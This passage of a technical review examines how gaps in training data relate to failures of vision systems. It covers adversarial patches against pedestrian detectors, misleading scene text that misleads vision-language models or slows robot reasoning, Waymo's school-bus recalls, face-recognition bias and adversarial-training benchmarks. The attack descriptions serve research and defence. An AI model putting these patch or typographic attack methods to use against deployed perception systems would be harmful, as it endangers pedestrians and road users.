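The random patch, which serves as a control, made at least one person disappear in about a fifth of images, so part of every other figure comes from covering people with something. The results for Faster R-CNN also support the complaint about average precision. Average precision was 29 points lower with T-SEA's patch than with random noise (53.4 compared with 82.5), but the share of images in which somebody disappeared was only 3 points higher.

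Attack success rates varied widely between driving datasets. A P³A patch developed on SSD succeeded on 52.7% of KITTI images and 77.0% of BDD100K images, averaged over the other seven detectors. The number of people in the images and how large they appear may explain part of this difference, because an attack counts as a success if the patch makes the detector miss even one distant pedestrian.

The physical test was much smaller. A pedestrian stood still, facing the camera, with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest, while a car approached at about 7 km/h. YOLOv4-tiny, a reduced version of YOLOv4, detected the person reliably when the paper was blank. When the paper carried the patch, the detector missed them for 2.3 seconds without a break, compared with 0.4 seconds or less for three earlier patches.

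That long gap came in the last four metres. At 7 km/h, a car can stop in about 0.3 metres, so even a late detection would matter. At 50 km/h, the car covers four metres in 0.3 seconds and needs about 14 metres to stop, so whether it hits the person depends on detections from farther away, where the gaps were shorter.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, developed one patch using two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Although the title refers to driving, the measured results come from two general photograph collections, MS COCO and PASCAL VOC. SSD was the only detector tested that had not been used to develop the patch. On MS COCO, its mean average precision was 52.1 with a plain white patch and 32.1 with the attack patch.

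A side comparison in the same paper includes patches developed on other pairs of detectors, which provides two more tests of transfer. Compared with a white patch, the patch developed without YOLOv5 lowered that detector's score from 53.8 to 28.2, and the one developed without Faster R-CNN lowered that detector's score from 45.6 to 33.9. The patches therefore transfer, but to very different degrees.

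These scores do not show how many objects vanished, which is the weakness Cao and colleagues describe. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the effect in a driving simulator to misplaced boxes and false detections. They show example pictures for the simulator and the printed patches but give no success rates for either.

### Transfer and shared training data

When a patch developed on one detector fools another, the two detectors must share some weakness. If they learned from similar images, they may share a coverage gap, such as a lack of people with large printed patterns on their chests. Similar images also teach detectors the same useful but fragile features, which Ilyas and colleagues showed networks rely on. Two detectors could share those features even if their training data covered every ordinary condition, so transfer does not distinguish between the two causes.

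Against the seven detectors in the table, the random patch succeeded on an average of 20% of images and P³A on 46%. Random noise on a person's chest is presumably about as rare in training data as an attack patch, so unfamiliarity alone would not explain the difference. Much of the effect therefore depends on the particular pattern. This is some evidence against a simple shortage of patterned clothing as the cause, but not against the broader explanation that the training data lacks attacked images.

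Neither patch study varied the detectors' training data. To test its effect directly, researchers would train the same detector separately on several datasets that differ only in, say, how many people wear boldly printed clothes, then develop a new patch against each version with the same effort. They would need new patches because a detector can resist a patch made for another model and still be vulnerable to one made for it.

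One result in Cao and colleagues' study does look like a coverage gap, although it concerns a defence. NAPGuard, a program that looks for patches in images, was trained on the same low-resolution photographs the attackers used. Its average precision was 99.5 on images from that collection but only 43 to 58 on four driving datasets, where people and patches take up less of the frame. A lack of small patches in its training data could explain the drop, but small patches are also inherently harder to find. Retraining NAPGuard on driving images would help separate these two explanations.

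### Misleading text in the scene

A typographic attack can mislead a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, by placing a legible word in the scene that contradicts what the scene shows. *QuISE* (2026) traces the problem to experiments from 2021, in which CLIP classified images by their misleading labels rather than by the objects pictured. The attacker needs a suitable word and a place to put it, but no specially calculated pattern or access to the model's weights.

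*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26% on a benchmark called SCAM. Text added digitally had much the same effect as real handwriting. These are general-purpose models, so the figure is not an error rate for driving. Driving models face a related difficulty, however, because they need to read road signs and so cannot simply ignore text.

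Words in a scene can also change a robotic agent's actions, as they did in CHAI, an earlier attack described in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026). The paper itself examines text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. On a moving vehicle, this delay could be dangerous even if the final answer were correct.

Like printed patches, misleading words have to stay effective as the view changes. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) varies font size, rotation, blur and contrast to measure how they affect such attacks. Models differ in robustness, so a protection that works for one may fail for another.

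Missing training data is a plausible cause here. In ordinary photographs, the writing on an object often matches what the object is, as on a jar of coffee. A model trained on few pictures where the two conflict gets little practice in telling which is correct. *QuISE* cites a related explanation, that CLIP's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, confuses written words with visual concepts. That confusion could come from the training data, the encoder's design or both. Comparing 99 finished models cannot show which, because the models differ in more than their training data. A test would need two copies of one model, only one of them trained on pictures where the writing contradicts the object.

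## Failures of deployed vision systems

Researchers running an attack test know what they changed, but when a vehicle in service makes a dangerous mistake, outsiders have to infer the cause, usually from company filings, regulators' questions and third-party footage. One of the fullest recent records covers how robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, behave around school buses.

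### Waymo and stopped school buses

In every US state, it is illegal to pass a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended while children get on or off. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a driverless Waymo going around such a bus. The regulator NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

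NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, in the Atlanta incident, the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the left side past the extended stop arm. Waymo said the car did this because the bus was blocking a driveway, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo Self-Driving Cabs After School Bus Incident*. The bus may also have hidden the stop arm from the car, which arrived on the other side.

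Austin produced a much longer record because its school district, Austin ISD, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. In its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 illegal passings between the start of the school year in August and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

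Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. Five of the 19 passings came after that letter. This is weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, and some of the cars may not have had it yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the school run, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

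On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already updated it, so no car had to be taken to a garage. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. Waymo also reported that none of the passings had caused a collision.

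### The fault named in the recall

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the fault. The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, a car already yielding to a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The fix stops the software from prioritizing clearing the bus's path over staying stopped while the bus's lights are flashing.

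In these cases the car had detected the bus and begun to yield to it, so a failure to see the bus does not explain them. The training data for a later stage, such as prediction, could still have had a gap. Developers often train prediction software on recorded traffic, and if the recordings included few buses stopped with their lights on, the new method may have had little to learn from. Waymo's filing does not mention training data, and its "Description of the cause" field is empty.

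The fault also explains only some of the passings. Waymo tied 12 citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 passings by 20 November, so at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo had not established. Several probably happened too early for the fault to have caused them. Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with the August release, which did not reach most cars until mid-September, but Austin's count starts in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools counted six passings from May onwards.

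### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, after the software fix but around the time of the recall, Austin's school district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for further tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Waymo called it a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". Its interest in light patterns suggests that its engineers thought recognising the signals might be part of the problem, even though the recall attributed the problem to prediction and priorities.

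FOX 7 Austin reports the next passings on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes the video of 19 December, in which a car slows but does not stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it.

These passings don't show that the data Waymo collected at the session was no help, because the cars may not have been running a model trained on it. The first passing came within days of the session, and the recordings could only have helped after Waymo had labeled them, retrained and tested the model, and sent it to the fleet. Even the urgent fix in the autumn, which may have needed no new data, took 18 days from the decision to the last car. In January, Waymo said it was still reviewing what it had collected. Nothing public shows whether any of the recordings ever reached a training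 set.

The session could also have filled only a narrow gap in the training data. Two cars recording ten frames a second for four hours would produce 288,000 frames per camera position, but all of them would show the same seven buses. If the buses stayed in the car park, the recordings would show no oncoming traffic, no side streets and no children stepping out from behind the bonnet. They could help a model recognise a particular maker's lights, but would do little to teach it when to move off again on a four-lane road.

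### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The school bus passing on 12 January 2026 has the most detailed public account because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, investigated it. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a clear, dry morning in Austin. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

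The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. According to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* (2026), Peña told the Senate in February that Waymo's remote workers give guidance but do not steer. It was therefore the software that acted on the worker's answer.

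Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Human drivers often pass Austin's buses, and the district has issued more than 7,000 violations, 24 of them to Waymo. These counts can't show who drives better without data on how often each group encounters a stopped bus. An assistant chief of the district's police instead compared repeat violations, telling FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation.

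Darkness and bad weather were not factors on 12 January. The car's question to the remote worker suggests that its software had detected a possible school bus but had not determined whether the signals were on. More training images of strobing lights might have let the software identify the signals without the worker's help. A better screen for the worker, or a rule that a car keeps waiting while its cameras show an extended stop arm, might also have kept the car from passing the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

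### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had fixed the fault. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). It wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

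NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is hard to reconcile with the published counts. Atlanta and Austin had recorded 25 school bus passings by 20 November 2025, and Austin had only about six more by mid-January. NHTSA must either have many reports that neither district had published by then or have left out many of the early ones. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency's filing marks the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

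Austin's own figures are too small to show whether the November update helped. There were about six passings in the eight weeks after 20 November, counting one on 14 January that the NTSB mentions, and roughly two of those weeks were holidays. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been nine in six school weeks. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be six or fewer by chance about one time in five.

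If Waymo's statement is accurate, the lack of citations since March is stronger evidence. Even at a rate of one passing every two school weeks, the roughly 20 school weeks between March and November would have produced about ten passings, and the probability of none would be about 1 in 22,000. However, a passing does not always lead to a citation, and the earliest event that Waymo ties to the recalled fault did not lead to one.

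Something therefore probably improved by the spring, possibly through retraining on the car-park recordings, a change to the driving rules, better instructions for remote workers or different routes during the school run. In February, Peña told senators that the company was examining every event and had already made many software changes, according to SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics* (2026). Because many changes happened at once, the drop in citations cannot be credited to any one of them.

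### Floods, roadworks and poor visibility

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On faster roads, these cars might detect standing water but only slow down instead of stopping, according to FOX Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The difficulty may be in judging depth, since a shallow puddle and an impassable flood can look much the same on the surface. Recordings of deep water on fast roads are presumably scarce, but the public account does not establish whether that contributed to the failure.

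As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive. This removed flooding from the cars' operational design domain (ODD) instead of adding it to the training data. The restriction protects people immediately, provided that Waymo knows where the floods are, but it doesn't change the model.

Waymo's failures on closed motorways look more like a gap in perception data. According to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after more than a dozen incidents in which they did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones. Kroth and colleagues found that public driving datasets rarely label roadworks, though Waymo's private data may differ. In November, California barred the company's cars from the state's freeways over such incidents, and Waymo stopped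 using freeways across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

A second recall in November had a different kind of cause. A Waymo followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something then blocked its view of the officer, and it had a collision. In that situation the car has to retain an instruction after the person who gave it is out of view, so recognising hand signals in single images would not be enough.

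In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.4 million Teslas equipped with the driver-assistance system sold as Full Self-Driving, after four collisions in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency is examining whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond properly. Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) mentions this investigation alongside a newer one into 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations.

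A camera facing a low sun can fail in two ways. The image may still faintly show the pedestrian, but a model trained on too few such images misses them. Or the glare may have saturated the sensor, leaving nothing in the image to recognise. More training data can help a model recognise the pedestrian only in the first case, although in the second it could teach the system to detect the glare and slow down. A rough way to tell the two apart is to check whether people can find the pedestrian in the crash footage. It is also unclear whether the images held enough information in the crashes behind Feldman and colleagues' study of flashing emergency lights, because that question was never publicly answered for those crashes either.

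### The Tempe crash

In the best-documented fatal case, a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB's 2019 final report reconstructed the software's actions second by second.

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. At 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres from her, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 28 metres. Over the next few seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily across the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

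Uber's self-driving software predicted the collision with the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The training data may have lacked people pushing bicycles at night, which could explain why the system kept changing the pedestrian's label. But a tracker that kept her position history would have detected something crossing the road regardless of the label, and without the one-second pause before braking, the car would at least have hit her more slowly. The NTSB did not attribute the crash to training data. It found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety management. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

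### Police face search

Road incidents are too few and too unevenly reported to show whether a deployed system fails some groups more often than others, but official laboratories have run large tests of face recognition. In a police face search, software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known people and returns the most similar faces above a set threshold. A false positive occurs when the person is not in the database and the software returns someone else's face.

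In December 2025, the British government published tests of the software that police use to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, ran the tests and found that the false positive rate differed greatly by ethnic group at one of the lower thresholds.

| Person searched for | Searches with a false positive | Expected in 10,000 such searches |
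|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The last two rows show that searches for Black women were about 25 times as likely as searches for Black men to return a stranger's face, a difference that a single figure for "Black" hides. A higher threshold reduces these errors but also returns fewer correct matches. The Guardian reported that police leaders raised the threshold because of the bias, then lowered it again after forces complained of losing leads. The danger to Black women therefore came partly from the software and partly from the threshold police chose.

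The government said it had bought a replacement algorithm that can run without statistically significant bias. If that proves true in use, the faces and photographs did not make the old algorithm's bias unavoidable. This would not show that the training data caused the bias, because the two companies' products differ in design as well as in data.

In 2019 NIST, the American standards institute, compared 189 face recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for some groups as for others. East Asian faces were among those with high error rates, but several algorithms developed in China had low error rates on them. Developers in China probably had far more East Asian faces to train on. NIST mentioned training data as a possible explanation but had no access to the training sets and did not claim to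 have tested it. The pattern is still what one would expect if coverage in the training data mattered, and it is harder to explain by lighting or face shape, since all the algorithms received the same pictures.

False facial recognition matches have led to wrongful arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family for a watch theft he had nothing to do with. A search with a poor surveillance image had returned his old driving-licence photograph. In 2023, the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The Washington Post had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025, and most of those arrested were Black.

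These cases prove that harm occurs, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate because police do not publish how many searches they run or how many matches they wrongly trust. The cases also involve factors other than software. In Williams's case, the picture was blurred, and a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft picked him out of a set of photographs. In a 2024 settlement with him, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone, but this does not change the algorithm or its training data.

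### Malicious attacks on vehicles in service

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously using an adversarial pattern against a vehicle in service. Researchers carried out all the successful attacks of this kind on commercial cars. People have interfered with driverless cars in cruder ways, as in 2023, when protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This required no calculation or knowledge of the model.

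This absence is reassuring up to a point. A printed pattern takes a lot of work for an uncertain result, and someone who wants to cause a crash can simply remove a stop sign. But an attack might well go unnoticed. If stickers hid a sign from a car's detector, the car's log would contain no sign, and an investigator would have to visit the junction before anyone cleaned the sign. When NHTSA questioned Waymo about school buses in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked for video and a description of the relevant signs and signals, but not whether anybody had tampered with them.

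### Why incident records rarely name training data

That same letter shows how little an investigation may reveal about training data. Its 12 numbered requests cover the role of remote workers, how Waymo detects and classifies stopped buses, every relevant design change since March 2020, and Waymo's view of the causes. NHTSA includes "data" in its definition of the system under investigation, but does not ask how many stopped school buses the training set contained, from which angles, or with which patterns of lights. If Waymo volunteered this information, it could ask NHTSA to keep it confidential.

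Recall reports have a related gap. They describe a faulty version of the software and a corrected one, but a company can report a "software update" whether it retrained its detector on 10,000 new pictures or changed one line of a planning rule. Updates also combine changes. Waymo's November release contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which the filing does not describe, so even if the release had completely fixed the problem, it would not have shown which change worked.

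Finding that a condition was missing from the training set would not prove that the gap caused the error, since models often work in conditions they were not trained on. Engineers would have to retrain the same model several times with the missing examples and several times with ordinary images in their place, then replay the recorded sensor data to see whether only the missing examples remove the error. Waymo could run this test, but outside investigators generally lack both the recordings and the model.

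Legal incentives probably discourage companies from publishing such a test. If a company admits that its training data lacked children beside school buses, people can ask in what other settings the data lacks children, whereas a fault in one release is limited to a known period. The incidents that reach the public are also a skewed sample. Austin found its passings because it had a camera on every bus, and a city without cameras could have the same failures and no record of them.

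## Trials of training on attack examples and generated data

Outside investigators can rarely retrain a company's model, but researchers can retrain their own to test directly whether gaps in training data make a model vulnerable to deliberate attacks. They add the attacked images that the training data lacked, then measure how many attacks still succeed. The trial is most informative when the test attacks differ from those used in training, because a real attacker can make a new pattern.

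### The training objective and the loop

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on images as the camera recorded them. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attacker adds a change δ from an allowed set S. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 of its 255 levels. The maximum sits inside the minimum, so the training algorithm has to attack every image before it can improve the weights. Their loop runs as follows:

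1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a small random change to each.
2. Work out for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it two levels in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than eight levels from the original, move it back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
4. Shift the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping their correct labels.
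5. Take the next batch and attack it using the new weights.

A pixel value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If it starts at 123 and darkening keeps raising the loss, it falls by 2 at each step to 113, then stops at 112. Ten steps find a damaging change but not necessarily the worst one, so resisting these attacks in training does not guarantee robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues also include accuracy on unattacked images in the loss, to balance it against robustness.

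The algorithm has to keep computing new attacks during training because the change that fools a network depends on its weights, which shift at every training step. Natural collection could not supply these attacked images, although it works for conditions such as fog, where a fleet's recordings remain useful for the next model. Attacked images still count towards completeness under ISO/PAS 8800 if an attack is a plausible disturbance for the system.

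### Generated images on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs. Carmon and colleagues eased this shortage by adding unlabelled photographs from outside the dataset. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) instead trained generative models on the original training set alone and used their output as extra images for adversarial training. Robust accuracy reached 66.10%, 8.96 points above the previous best without outside photographs.

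A generator trained only on those 50,000 photographs has no information about conditions they lack, so its images ease the shortage of samples but do not add missing conditions such as fog. Even unrealistic images drawn from a Gaussian distribution improved robustness, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from having more points at which to train against attacks.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a better generator to make 50 million images and reached 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues then examined how much further this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. One of the formulas they fitted to the results was

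loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but E remains however large both become. E also depends on image quality, which they measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This compares the statistics of two sets of images and equals zero for a perfect match. Poorer generated images raise E, so adding more of them cannot fully compensate for their quality.

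The formula also predicts the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between the network and the data. With a good generator, the best use of ten times as much computing is a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. By this measure, the 2023 network was too large for its data. The next table compares it with three networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The 2023 network's accuracy without attack comes from a copy of a public leaderboard on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website.

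| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 network, 267 million weights | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Same training compute, 79 million weights | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Trained on generated images only | 93.27% | 71.7% |
| Largest run, 500 million training samples | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The smaller network did slightly better than the 2023 one because it trained on more images. The largest run used 300 million different generated images and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It mixed in one original photograph for every seven generated images, so each original appeared about 1,250 times, with a newly computed attack each time. The resulting network's robust accuracy was three points higher than the 2023 network's.

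### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. This is up to a billion times the computation used in their largest run, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond their measurements. It also assumes current training methods, and a more efficient method could require less computation.

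Part of the ceiling on accuracy under attack comes from the test itself. AutoAttack made the researchers' best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to classify these attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object, and in others, such as an image of a horse, the attack had created a recognisable picture of a different class.

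Those 727 images do not qualify as adversarial examples, because an adversarial example is supposed to remain recognizable to a person. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the network still misclassifies 1,902 images that people could recognize. If people also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

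The match may be partly a coincidence. All three people belonged to the research team, and the images they saw were chosen because those images had fooled one particular network. A different network would have produced a different set. The attack clearly affected the people too, since their accuracy was 25% lower on those images than on the unattacked versions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Published scores have changed little since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the leaderboard most researchers in the field use, and the newest of these networks are from 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still calls the 2023 recipe the state of the art. It adds a step to that recipe that aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of the image generator, using 1 million, 20 million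 or 50 million generated images.

*MeanSparse* (2024) has the highest score under attack in Bunzel's list, 75.28%, and scores 93.6% on unattacked images. It is added to an already trained network to suppress small variations in the network's internal signals, and it does not change the training data.

MeanSparse's advantage may also disappear against an attack designed for it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 44.78% under AutoAttack but only 42.25% under an attack adapted to it. The same network without MeanSparse scores 42.66%, so adding it brought no real improvement there. Something similar may have happened on CIFAR-10, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still places the Bartoldson network first on that leaderboard despite its lower AutoAttack score. The 73.71% from 2024 is therefore the safest figure for the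 best public result, although researchers may have better networks that they never submitted.

### Training detectors on patches and noise

Faint changes to tiny photographs poorly represent the printed patterns an attacker could put beside a road. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to object detectors, using larger patterns. The objective has the same form as before, except that L is the detector's loss and a mask confines the strong changes to small areas.

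During training, each box around an object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. Its position is random, because a detector could otherwise learn to locate an object from its patch. For a square box, the patch covers 16% of the area. The method divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half where changes have the most effect on the loss. It also adds faint noise of up to 4 levels across the whole image.

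The researchers then attacked the detectors, all versions of Faster R-CNN, with patterns that differed from the training patches. AdvPatch is a patch held in front of a person. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover most of a person's clothing, and AdvCaT resembles camouflage. The attacker had full access to each detector. The scores are average precision for people, with a 50% overlap counting as a correct detection.

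| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT (selected patch areas and noise) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The patches and noise used in training did not look like printed clothing, yet PBCAT raised the detector's score against both clothing attacks from almost zero to more than 56. The detector must therefore have learned something more general than the appearance of its training attacks. A dataset does not need an example of every attack, which would be impossible to provide because nobody could list them all.

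In the same table, training on patches alone gave no protection, even against another patch. Enlarging the attacked area did not reliably help either. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the side length of the training patch reduced the AdvTexture score from 50.8 to 24.6. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a large patch destroys too much information about the object, whereas faint noise covers the whole image but leaves the object visible.

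Results on other detectors were less consistent, which suggests that the benefit of a given set of attack examples depends on the detector as well as the attack. Training on faint noise reduced the AdvPatch score of FCOS, a simpler one-stage detector, from 53.9 to 29.9, while PBCAT raised it to 58.0. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

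### A benchmark of 94 patches

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a separate program that searches for patches and covers them, usually with black, before the detector receives the image. Many of these programs learn from examples, so gaps in their own training data can weaken them, as with NAPGuard on driving images.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset to compare such defences. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches. For the attacks that hide people, they pasted each patch onto every person in 1,000 photographs from two public collections. The full dataset has 94,000 images, 56,400 for training and 37,600 for testing.

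Its patches are less varied than those totals suggest. Eight of the 13 methods account for 88 of the patches, with each method supplying one per detector, and three of those eight are variants of the same attack, T-SEA. The other five methods supply only six patches in total.

The next table gives average precision for people, averaged over the 11 detectors. Each patch was tested on the detector used to develop it.

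| Defence | How it looks for a patch | No patch | With hiding patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.7 | 30.7 |
| SAC | Network trained to outline patches | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| PAD | Areas that do not fit their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 |
| Adyolo | Detector with "patch" as an extra class | 92.7 | 63.1 |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained to find patches | 92.7 | 75.9 |
| DIFFender | Text-guided image generator | 86.6 | 56.2 |
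| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images cannot reproduce | 89.4 | 76.5 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 86.6 | 71.6 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the detector | 91.0 | 56.7 |
| Jedi | Areas of dense, random-looking detail | 87.9 | 58.9 |

Every defence helped on average, but none brought the score back to its level without patches. NutNet had the best average and the highest worst-case score, 55.8, compared with 6.4 for Zmask. It needs no examples of attacks because it learns what clean images look like and flags anything else. It therefore depends on how much its clean images cover, and might also flag an unusual coat or a wheelchair, though the benchmark did not test this.

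PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on phone photographs of printed patches, it found and removed the patches, but it sometimes mistook people for patches and covered them too, which is a more dangerous weakness than its slowness.

### Why natural-looking patches get through

Some attacks use an image generator to make a patch that looks like an ordinary picture, such as a dog, and defences often miss these patches. Earlier researchers attributed this to high frequencies, meaning fine detail that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. They believed that most attack patches contain a distinctive kind of fine detail, while natural-looking ones blend into their surroundings.

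Zheng and colleagues found little difference between the frequencies in ordinary and natural-looking patches. They then used FID to compare the patches' overall statistics. Among patches made to fool the detector DDETR, the three ordinary kinds had distances of 61 to 97 from one another and 107 to 137 from the two natural-looking kinds. If a program were trained mostly on ordinary patches, the natural-looking ones would therefore differ from most of its training data, despite their similar frequencies.

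One exception in the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) supports this explanation. An ordinary patch, made with TC-EGA to fool YOLOv2, does not look natural, but it is statistically far from the others and got past the defences more often. With NAPGuard in place, YOLOv2's average precision was 47.5 against this patch and 72.9 against T-SEA. In this case, statistical distance rather than natural appearance predicted the failure.

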